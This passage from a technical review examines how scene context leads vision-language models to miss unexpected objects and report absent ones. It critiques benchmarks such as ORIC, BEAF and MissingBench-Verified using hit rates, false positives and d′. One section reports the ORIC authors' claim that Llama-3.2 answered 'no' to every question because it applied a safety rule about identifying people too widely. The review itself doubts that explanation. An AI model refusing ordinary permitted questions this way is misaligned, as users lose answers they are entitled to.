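A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, and a language model, which produces the answer. To find out where the reliance on context arises, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the tokens that Qwen2-VL's encoder produced for each Hard ImageNet photograph and trained simple classifiers to recognise each object from the average. These classifiers missed more objects in photographs without the usual cues than in photographs with them. The gap was about 6 to 8 points, similar to that of the whole model. The researchers conclude that much of the problem lies in the encoder.

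The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The classifiers learned from photographs in which the objects mostly have their usual surroundings, so they would pick up the cues even if the encoder represented the objects perfectly. Averaging also mixes a small object's tokens with those of a large background. Objects with large gaps in the classifiers often did not have large gaps in the full model. The correlation between the two gaps was only 0.25, or 0.48 when calculated from rankings.

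*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that the errors arise in the later stages. The researchers showed three small models pictures of animals with an altered number of legs, and the models almost always gave the wrong number. They then trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw an image from the tokens in the last layer of the language model. People who viewed the redrawn animals counted the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of cases. The information had passed through the whole network, but the models didn't use it in their answers. The experiment tested large, clear features of a single animal. An encoder may still lose a small or half-hidden object, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

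### Unlikely objects that are present and likely ones that are absent

SpurLens compares photographs of the same object, whereas Li and colleagues choose which objects to ask about in each photograph. Their benchmark, ORIC, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. Half the questions are about objects that are present but unexpected, and half are about absent objects that would fit the scene.

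The candidates for unexpected objects are the smaller half, by area, of the labelled objects in a photograph. GPT-5 receives only the names of the larger objects and predicts whether a candidate is likely to be there too. Candidates for which it answers "no" can become questions. For absent objects, CLIP finds a similar photograph and then scores how well the name of each missing object matches it. The best matches become questions.

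In a pilot with 50 POPE questions, Li and colleagues changed the object each question asked about but kept the photographs and the correct answers. A question about a bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle, and a question about a truck in a field with a cow became one about a sheep. Four models, including GPT-5, got 96 to 100% right with the original objects and about 60% with the new ones.

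Visual difficulty could still explain the drop. Li and colleagues rule it out because the photographs were the same, but the targets were different. A vehicle behind a baseball field is likely to be smaller and less clear than a bat in a player's hands, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. The test used only 50 hand-picked questions, so it shows that such questions exist but provides little evidence of how much of the difficulty comes from context.

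#### Results and the effect of each choice

On the full benchmark, GPT-5 recognised 70.9% of the present objects and correctly rejected 86.6% of the absent ones. Li and colleagues report 88.6% for the absent objects, but their overall score and share of "yes" answers both imply 86.6%. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 74.6% of the present objects and rejected 84.7% of the absent ones.

They also measured the effect of each choice by comparing the selected objects with random ones:

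| Model | Hits: random / unexpected objects | False positives: random / likely objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 / 71.9 | 3.9 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 / 74.3 | 2.9 / 16.1 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 / 68.8 | 2.2 / 18.3 |
| Emu3 | 67.3 / 48.8 | 2.7 / 18.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5 / 91.6 | 14.5 / 47.0 |

Part of the loss in hits comes from size, because the method picks from the smaller half of the objects. Small objects make up 44.8% of the present objects in ORIC and 27.6% in POPE. Li and colleagues therefore compared hit rates within three size groups:

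| Model | Small: POPE / ORIC | Medium: POPE / ORIC | Large: POPE / ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2 / 67.9 | 88.5 / 71.7 | 94.3 / 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0 / 70.0 | 89.7 / 77.7 | 96.4 / 85.2 |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3 / 63.6 | 90.4 / 77.6 | 96.3 / 86.5 |

GPT-5's hit rate in this comparison is about 88% on POPE and 72% on ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mixture of object sizes, its rate would fall to about 85%, so size explains about 3 of the 16 points. The other 13 are a better estimate of the effect of context, although an unexpected object may also be more hidden or blurred than an expected one of the same size. ORIC may also be harder for GPT-5 than for other models, because GPT-5 chose which objects count as unexpected and its answers about photographs may follow the same expectations.

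#### Why ORIC seems to show worse discrimination

GPT-5's d′ is about 2.5 on POPE and 1.7 on ORIC, with a criterion of about +0.3 on both. The apparent contrast with the SpurLens result, in which the criterion moved and d′ hardly changed, comes from ORIC's design. ORIC measures hits in settings that make the object unlikely and false positives in settings that make it likely. In the hydrant table, it covers only the warehouse with a hydrant and the street without one.

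On COCO, LLaVA's d′ was 2.5 with the cue and 2.8 without it. Combining its hit rate without the cue (79.6%) and its false-positive rate with the cue (21.8%), as ORIC does, gives a d′ of only 1.6 and a criterion of about zero. A model can therefore discriminate equally well in every setting and still do badly on ORIC if its criterion changes with the setting. ORIC's low scores show that context affects the answers, but not that models are worse at detecting unexpected objects.

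In ORIC's questions, the objects that are present are unlikely in their scenes and the absent ones are likely, so a model could do well by working out what the scene suggests and answering the opposite. No existing model appears to use this shortcut, but a model trained on such questions could learn it.

#### Retraining on 600 questions

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-type questions made from separate photographs. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the training reinforced those with the right answer in the right format.

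Accuracy on ORIC rose from 79.6% to 82.9%. Most of the gain came from a drop in false positives, from 15.3% to 10.2%, while hits rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. Discrimination improved, with d′ rising from 1.7 to 2.0, but the model was still almost as likely as before to miss an unexpected object.

The experiment lacks a control group trained on 600 ordinary questions, so the gain may not depend on the unusual pairings. The model could also have partly learned the shortcut of answering against expectation, though results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. On 200 questions from AMBER, which ask about objects, their attributes and their relations, the score rose from 87.5 to 90.5, and on 200 from HallusionBench it stayed about the same. Questions about likely objects that are present would be a more direct check, because a model using the shortcut would start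 to get them wrong.

### Wrong labels and selection by CLIP

ORIC takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, so an object that the annotators missed counts as absent. Its use of CLIP makes such errors more likely, because CLIP gives high scores to objects that are in a scene as well as to objects that would fit it. Choosing the unlabelled object with the highest score therefore favours objects that the annotators overlooked. It also favours objects that resemble something in the picture, such as a sheep when the picture shows a cow in a field. A model that answers "yes" to the sheep may be confusing the two animals, and the field may have little to do with its answer.

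Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand, 150 about present objects and 150 about absent ones, and found three faulty questions in each group. A rate of 2% would account for at most about a seventh of GPT-5's false positives, but with a sample this small the true rate could be nearly 6%, which would account for up to two fifths. They also had people answer 200 of the questions and used these answers in place of the labels. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6 against the human answers and 79.6 against COCO's labels on the full benchmark. If wrong labels had caused many of its errors, it should have scored higher against the human answers.

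In the same check, the team rated the object as strongly at odds with the setting in 169 of the 300 pairings and as borderline in 125.

Li and colleagues also sorted errors that three models made under every wording of the question. They attribute nearly half to expectations from the scene as a whole and conclude that these expectations are the greatest challenge. But about half of the questions in the hand-checked sample are of this type, so scene-level questions account for no more than their share of the errors. Questions about incomplete sets, such as a knife and fork without a spoon, are the overrepresented type, making up 11% of the questions but 19% of the errors.

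### One model with two opposite results

Llama-3.2 answered "no" to every question in ORIC. It also answered "no" to every POPE question that Li and colleagues asked, so the unusual pairings in ORIC can't explain its answers. In SpurLens, however, it recognised 95.0% of the COCO objects shown with their strongest cue and 80.0% of those shown without it.

The two teams worded their questions differently. Hosseini and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Li and colleagues asked the model to answer based on the image, searched its response for either word, and had GPT-5 interpret the response if neither appeared. They may also have used different versions of the model. SpurLens names the "Instruct" version, which has extra training in following instructions, while ORIC gives the model's name without that word. A version without this training might not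 answer the question, and GPT-5 could easily interpret a rambling response as "no".

Li and colleagues blame a safety rule about identifying people, which they say the model applies too widely. That could explain refusals to answer, but if SpurLens used the same model, the rule would have to be inactive there. Whatever the cause, the 0% score on present objects reflects the set-up and does not measure what Llama-3.2 can recognise. A few questions about large, obvious objects would have revealed the problem before the test.

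### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments date from between August 2025 and early 2026, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Among the models tested, newer ones aren't consistently less dependent on context. Qwen3.5's gaps in SpurLens are as large as those of older models. GPT-5 recognised a gymnast's horizontal bar 22.7 percentage points less often without a foam pit in view and a dog sled 13.3 points less often without snow, but the gap for seat belts was only 2 points. Selecting the largest gaps again accounts for part of their size.

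In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) report low scores for recent models on photographs from which an editing program had removed one of two things that usually go together, such as the wheels of a skateboard. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, and the older Qwen3-VL-32B answered 64.5%. Many of the questions are misleading. One asks whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard, when the right answer is "neither". The scores therefore can't be read as false-positive rates. Across all models, accuracy was 31.6% on misleading questions and 57.8% on direct ones.

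Zhou and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning behind the tested models' wrong answers. It attributed 34.8% of the errors to the scene, 33.2% to an activity that suggested the missing object, and 26.9% to a visible object that suggested its missing part. The first two categories are hard to tell apart, since a person in a batting stance is part of a baseball scene. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. Several kinds of context seem to matter, but the percentages are too uncertain to rank them.

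*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) reports much more favourable results for image descriptions. It compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. The four older models often mentioned things that weren't there, especially in the film stills. The five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, rarely did, and their descriptions were about as accurate as the best human ones.

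The progress is clear, but the task gives a model few chances to report an absent object. The prompt asked for one sentence and told the models to leave out objects that don't help explain the scene. A model can therefore skip anything it is unsure of, whereas a yes/no question forces a decision. Murlidaran and Eckstein also count a misidentified object as a recognition error, not a hallucination, so describing a cow as a sheep would be a recognition error in their study but a false positive in POPE and ORIC. A model with no hallucinations in 200 pictures could still have a true hallucination rate of up to 1.5% per picture.

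Longer descriptions do show the effect of context. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO photographs in detail, it mentioned the absent target in 8.8% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 1.4% of those without. With yes/no questions, it made the same error at rates of 13.5% and 1.8%. The model therefore makes this error even when no one suggests the object to it, though somewhat less often.

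A low overall rate is also compatible with a high rate in particular scenes. If a share β of the photographs without an object contain its cue, the overall false-positive rate is:

F = (1 − β) × F without the cue + β × F with the cue

With LLaVA's COCO rates and a cue in 5% of the photographs, F is 0.95 × 2.7% + 0.05 × 21.8%, or about 3.7%. On a random sample of photographs, the model would be right more than 96% of the time, even though it reports the absent object in more than a fifth of the scenes that suggest it.

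## Photographs from which an object or part has been erased

Target objects differ in size, clarity and labelling between photographs, and between questions about the same photograph. Researchers avoid these differences by asking the same question about a photograph and about a copy from which an editing program has removed the object and filled the hole, a process called inpainting. They calculate the hit rate from answers about the originals and the false-positive rate from answers about the copies.

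Asking the same question about the original photograph and the edited copy keeps the wording and the scene constant. A "yes" to the original also suggests that the model can link the name to the object and detect it at that size. A well-edited copy looks more natural than a picture with a black mask, or one whose object tokens are missing, as in SpurLens. But the original doesn't control for the effects of editing, which would require a third picture in which the same program has erased something irrelevant to the question.

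### Removing one kind of object

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, took 500 COCO photographs and made 1,727 copies, each without one kind of object. In one of their examples, the original shows an apple and the copy doesn't. The question "Is there an apple?" then has four possible outcomes:

| Answer to the original | Answer to the copy | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding |
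| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness ("yes") |
| No | No | Stubbornness ("no") |
| No | Yes | Ignorance |

A fifth measure, indecision, is the share of questions about the other objects for which the edit changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The main score is closely related to the rates used so far. True understanding and stubborn "yes" answers add up to the hit rate H. Ignorance and stubborn "yes" answers add up to the false-positive rate F on the copies. Therefore:

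true understanding = H − F + ignorance

Ignorance never exceeded 0.6%, so true understanding is almost exactly the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. The last two columns below give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the same rates.

| Model | Hits | False positives after erasing | True understanding | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra 7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 1.47 | −0.26 |
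| InstructBLIP 7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 1.26 | −0.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 1.25 | −1.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 0.67 | −1.36 |

The smaller LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 are equally good at telling present objects from erased ones. Their true understanding scores differ by eight points because mPLUG-Owl2 says "yes" more readily. The smaller InstructBLIP scores slightly higher than the smaller LLaVA, although it is worse at telling present objects from erased ones. A model's rank on this measure therefore depends partly on how readily it says "yes".

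Ordinary accuracy on the same dataset was much higher, at 69 to 85%, because most of the questions concern objects that no one had erased. The published precision and recall imply that the smaller LLaVA wrongly reported about 25% of all absent objects as present, compared with 61% of the erased ones. An erased object fits its scene unusually well because it was once there, but the edit may also have left traces of it. Indecision was only 5 to 7%, so editing a photograph did not generally disrupt the answers.

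Erasing an object also changes the context of everything else in the picture. In one scene, erasing either a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers about other objects.

### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, measured this effect on the other objects. They picked a target in a COCO photograph and a second object that often appears with it, then used an image generator to replace the target with something that rarely appears with the second object. In their illustration, a bear with skis under its paw stands where a skier would be. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited images from 757 photographs.

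They asked about the second object (present before and after the edit), an absent object that often accompanies the original target, and the new object. The table shows their accuracies converted into misses and false positives.

| Model | Misses of the second object, before / after | False positives for the absent object, before / after | Misses of the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 9.1 / 13.6 | 18.9 / 17.8 | 6.8 |
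| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 17.2 / 20.8 | 5.2 / 5.0 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 9.0 / 14.4 | 24.8 / 14.6 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2 / 13.4 | 21.9 / 19.1 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 11.1 / 13.9 | 27.6 / 20.5 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 18.2 / 22.1 | 6.3 / 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.0 / 31.8 | 2.4 / 1.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 / 24.5 | 9.0 / 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 / 26.2 | 12.6 / 12.3 | 21.4 |

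After the replacement, every model missed the second object more often and reported the absent one less often. Both changes would be expected if removing an object that usually appears with the one asked about makes a model less likely to answer "yes", as in the SpurLens results. The changes are much smaller than the SpurLens gaps on COCO. For six of the nine models, false positives fell by 1.5 points or less. Here the rest of the scene stays in place, and nobody searched for the most influential cue.

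Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra misses may come from the editing, which can damage the second object when it is close to the first. Replacing the first object with another that suits the scene would show how much damage the editing does by itself.

The last column is harder to interpret. It counts misses, although Xu and colleagues call it a hallucination rate, and they give no comparison with the same objects in ordinary surroundings. Six of the nine models missed the new, out-of-place object less often than they missed the second object in the unedited photograph, perhaps because the generator drew the new objects large and clear. The researchers cite Qwen2.5-VL's rate of 27.3% as a sign that newer models may be more susceptible to misleading associations. But that model also missed 30.0% of the second objects in unedited photographs, so it seems to be generally biased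 toward answering "no".

### Removing an essential part

When someone erases part of an object, the rest of the object becomes the context, and it predicts the part far more strongly than a living room predicts a television or any other room predicts its furniture. Photographs hardly ever show a bicycle without a handlebar, for example. In the hydrant calculation, evidence that was 1,000 times more likely if there was no hydrant reduced the probability of a hydrant in a street to 0.04%. If 99.9% of photographed bicycles have handlebars, equally strong evidence against a handlebar only reduces its probability to 50%. Parts are also often small, and the surrounding object shares their colour and texture.

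*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 452 pairs based on 175 photographs from Wikimedia Commons. Each pair was made by erasing one part that the object needs to function, such as an aircraft's vertical stabiliser, a kettle's spout or the sip hole in a cup lid. The generative editor Nano Banana 2 made 64% of the edits, and people using a manual erasing tool made the rest. The models had to give a short reason and then say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

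In October 2026 the team put the question to nine models released that year. The table gives percentages. For the original photographs, either "visible" answer counts as right.

| Model | Originals: right | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible (right) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 70.1 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 26.5 | 13.1 | 60.4 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
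| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 54.2 | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 33.2 | 16.8 | 50.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 35.6 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 2.8 | −1.5 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 34.3 | 19.5 | 46.2 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 45.1 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 39.2 | 18.1 | 42.7 | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 57.1 | 3.3 | 39.6 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
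| Three annotators | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 5.3 | −0.7 |

The models were almost always right about the originals but reported 30 to 60% of the missing parts as visible. When they were wrong about a missing part, every model answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". Ranking the models by sensitivity (d′) gives a different order from ranking them by correct answers on the edited images. GPT-6.1 Sol is fifth on the edited images but has the highest d′, because it made only one error on the originals. Five errors would have lowered its d′ from 2.8 to about 2.2, so the exact order is uncertain.

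All nine models tend to say that the part is there. According to the ideal-observer formula, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answers as if the odds in favour of the part were about 10 to 1, which is if anything too low for ordinary photographs. The larger problem is that the models extract too little evidence from the picture to overcome a strong expectation that the part is there. At odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the part, an ideal observer would report about 8% of missing parts as present if it had the annotators' sensitivity, and 97% if it had Claude's.

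The models tend to fail on the same pictures. All nine failed on 73 items and all nine succeeded on 72. If their errors were independent, we'd expect less than one item of each kind. The models evidently share some source of difficulty, such as small parts or strong expectations, but we can't tell which from these counts.

The error also occurs when the question doesn't name the part. Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every visible part, using a slightly larger set of 464 pairs. The models listed 86 to 90% of the parts that were present and 20 to 49% of the missing ones. After a correction for omitted parts, the five models ranked in the same order as before.

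#### Why the human score is a little too high

Luo and colleagues sent an item back for re-editing if at least two of the three annotators saw the part in the edited image, missed it in the original, or found the editing obvious. The majority is therefore right about every item in the final set. This rule made little difference to the annotators' score, since only 21 items went back. Even if all three annotators had been wrong about all 21 edited images the first time, their score would have been about 93%.

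The annotators had other advantages over the models. Each annotator looked at all the originals and edited copies in shuffled order, including up to ten edits of one photograph. Someone who has already seen the intact bicycle, or the same bicycle without its wheel, knows what to look for. The annotators were also told that some images had been edited and asked to rate the signs of editing, while the models received one image at a time and no such hint. Testing people who saw only one version of each photograph would be fairer, but these advantages are unlikely to account for a gap of 28 to 58 points.

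#### A detector report that the part is missing

Luo and colleagues also tested the models with an invented object-detector report that the part had not been found. When the report came before the question, the average share of correct answers on edited images rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. When the models answered first and then received the report with a request to reconsider, it rose to 66.1%. Kimi K2.5 improved the most, from 45.1% to 75.0%. The models still kept between 44% and 85% of their initial wrong answers.

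The later report worked better for every model, but the request to reconsider may have contributed to this. The report was also always true, so a model that simply deferred to it would improve too, and the experiment can't distinguish this from better use of evidence. Giving the same report about the intact originals would show how many correct answers the models change.

Real detectors would rarely have provided such a report. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 detected the named part in 85.8% of the originals and in 74.1% of the images that lacked it. Grounding DINO's figures were 90.0% and 89.2%, so its output barely depended on whether the part was there.

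### What the model's internal state contains

A model might fail to detect that a part is missing, or it might detect the absence and still answer from expectation. Luo and colleagues looked for evidence of which happens inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The model answered correctly for 97.1% of the original images but only 29.4% of the edited ones.

They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell edited images from originals using the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to answer. The probe's AUC was 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer to the last. The model's own answers, when it had to reply without reasoning, separated the images with an AUC of 0.82. One interpretation is that the information is present inside the model but gets lost when the model turns it into an answer.

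But the probe may have learned to recognise editing. Nano Banana 2 redraws the whole picture, usually at a different resolution, and the AUC was already 0.87 after a single layer. Luo and colleagues also trained probes on small regions of the image, and a probe trained far from the missing part separated the two sets as well as one trained where the part had been (0.734 and 0.727). They therefore accept that the probe doesn't show that the model represents the absence. The leg-counting experiment described earlier is better evidence that information can pass through a model unused.

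The team also tried steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the internal state while the model works. They used the average difference between the states for edited and original images. In a separate test, they told the model that it was a careful visual inspector and asked it to think step by step. Converting the results to d′ shows what changed:

| Condition | "Not visible": edited images | "Not visible": originals | d′ | c |
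|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, all pairs | 29.4% | 2.9% | 1.35 | −1.22 |
| Careful-inspector prompt | 45.6% | 7.5% | 1.33 | −0.78 |
| No steering, 179 held-out pairs | 27.9% | 2.8% | 1.33 | −1.25 |
| Moderate steering | 45.8% | 7.8% | 1.31 | −0.76 |
| Strong steering | 65.2% | 21.8% | 1.17 | −0.19 |

Strong steering raised the average of the two accuracies from 62.6% to 71.7%, which Luo and colleagues describe as recovering part of the gap. But sensitivity did not improve, meaning the model was no better at telling whether a part was missing. Both the steering and the new prompt made it more likely to answer "not visible", whether or not the part was there. That is useful where missing a fault is worse than a false alarm.

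### Traces of the object and of the editing

An editing program may leave evidence that the object was there. The outlines that programs use to select an object usually leave out its shadow, and Moon and colleagues found shadows, afterimages and fragments in their automatic edits. If a cat's tail is still in the picture, it is reasonable for a model to report a cat. Such remnants inflate the measured false-positive rate, so the team had people sort the edits and repair the faulty ones by hand.

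They also checked the erased regions with CLIP. The average match between the region and the object's name fell from 53.7 to 47.9, but this drop is hard to judge without the score for a region that never held the object. Xu and colleagues provide something closer to a baseline. When they replaced one object with another, the match with the original object's name fell from 26.5 to 22.4. The new object's name had scored 20.6 before the replacement. The name of the removed object therefore still matched slightly better than the name of one that had never been in the picture, although the removed object also suits the surroundings better.

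Traces of the editing can instead reduce false positives. If a model uses a blurred or oddly smooth patch as a cue that something is missing, it will make fewer false positives than it would on a real photograph of the same scene without the object. Luo and colleagues' annotators rated the signs of editing at 2.8 out of 5 for edited images and 1.4 for originals.

The program may also fill the gap with what usually appears there. Xiao and colleagues did not use a generative model for ImageNet-9 because of this risk. The program may replace a book on a shelf with another book, or a kettle's spout with another spout. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether the object or part is present may then be correct. People who inspect every image can catch this, but an automatic check may miss it if it has learned the same associations as the program or the model under test.

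Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measured how much descriptions of a scene change when an object is erased. They made 1,306 edited copies of 307 scenes with Nano Banana 2 and compared 19 models with human participants, who each saw at most one version of a scene. The models' descriptions depended more on large and central objects than the participants' did, and less on whether people were in the scene. Wen and colleagues found the same differences after remaking every copy with MAT, an older inpainting network that works quite differently, which suggests that the findings don't depend on the editing program.

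They also checked for changes outside the erased area. In one picture, removing a television had also removed its pink glow from the wall. The size of the erased object correlated only weakly (−0.17) with how well the rest of the picture was preserved. Only one model's descriptions differed significantly from people's in how these changes affected them. Together, the checks make it unlikely that Nano Banana 2 caused the main findings. But they can't rule out faults that both programs share, since the team used the same outlines for both.

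A similar control would be easy to add to MissingBench-Verified. The released data record whether the generative editor or the manual tool made each edit, so anyone can compare the models' errors on the two groups.

Researchers can also erase objects to select images for other experiments. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models locate objects and wanted to exclude cases in which the background alone was enough to produce the answer. They kept an object only if all three of their models identified it in the original image and none did after its removal. That left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. The excluded objects include those that a model missed in the original image, so their number doesn't measure how often the background was enough.

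### Retraining models on photographs without the object

*SpurLens* and the benchmarks above measure false positives, and PURGE is an attempt to reduce them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it. PURGE trains a model on about 8,000 examples whose answers it should keep and 8,000 whose answers it should unlearn, all from COCO's training photographs. There are three ways to choose them:

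- **PURGE-D** keeps "yes" for objects with the background masked and unlearns it for backgrounds with the object masked. It also trains on some absent objects with the answer "no".
- **PURGE-H** queries the model about original photographs and copies without the object, keeps its right answers and unlearns its wrong ones.
- **PURGE-M** uses unedited photographs. It keeps "yes" for objects without their usual cue and unlearns it for cues without the object, with the cues chosen by the SpurLens method.

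The most successful version of the training penalises the unwanted answer relative to the original model. If p is the probability that the model now gives this answer and p₀ the probability before training, the penalty is:

(2λ/β) × ln [1 + (p/p₀)^β]

Here λ sets the strength of the unlearning, and β sets how quickly the pressure eases as p falls. At the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, the pressure is still 77% of its starting value when p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀. The training changes a small set of added weights in the language model and, in two of the three models, the layer that passes image information to it. It doesn't change the image encoder.

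False positives fell sharply on all three kinds of test image:

| Test images without the object | Before | PURGE-D | PURGE-H | PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object masked | 61.2% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Object erased and filled in | 64.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Unedited, usual cue present | 56.0% | 14.9% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

A model trained on masked images could learn to answer "no" whenever an image contains a mask. This can't fully explain the improvement on edited photographs, because PURGE-M trains only on unedited photographs and still improved on the edited ones.

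Some of the remaining "yes" answers on inpainted images may be correct because the object is still visible. When the researchers checked 5,000 of these images with Grounding DINO, it confirmed that the object was gone in only 80%. The rest could still contain the object, which would account for most of the remaining "yes" answers. But Grounding DINO often detects objects that are absent, and the researchers found no faulty images when they reviewed a tenth of the data by hand.

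#### Whether the model still recognises real objects

Training with PURGE-M raised the hit rate on POPE's random questions from 54.5% to 96.2% for LLaVA-1.6, from 80.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 78.8% to 92.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. On three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers changed from right to wrong after training.

The scores before training are suspiciously low, though. LLaVA-1.6 scored 67.2% on these POPE questions, while Xu and colleagues measured 87.1% on POPE for another model of the same generation. Before training, all three models also did better on POPE's adversarial questions than on its random ones, although the adversarial questions are meant to be harder.

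A second check, on photographs from the same COCO collection as the training data, adds to the doubt. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for photographs that show the usual cue, with and without the object:

| Model | Before: hits / false positives | After PURGE-M: hits / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 60 / 68 | 83 / 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 / 54 | 87 / 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 / 53 | 72 / 42 |

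Before training, LLaVA reported absent objects more often than present ones, which is worse than guessing. In SpurLens, LLaVA-1.6 did far better on COCO photographs with the strongest cue. Different photographs and cues could explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a result below chance. Something in how the PURGE team posed the questions, read the answers or labelled the images probably lowered the starting scores. If so, the training may have corrected that problem as well as reducing the model's reliance on context.

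After training, false positives were also much higher in this check (37 to 42%) than in the earlier table (19.8% for the same kind of image). The paper doesn't explain the difference. False positives fell without a loss of hits in both checks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training the same models on the same photographs with ordinary "yes" and "no" labels would show how much of the improvement requires unlearning.
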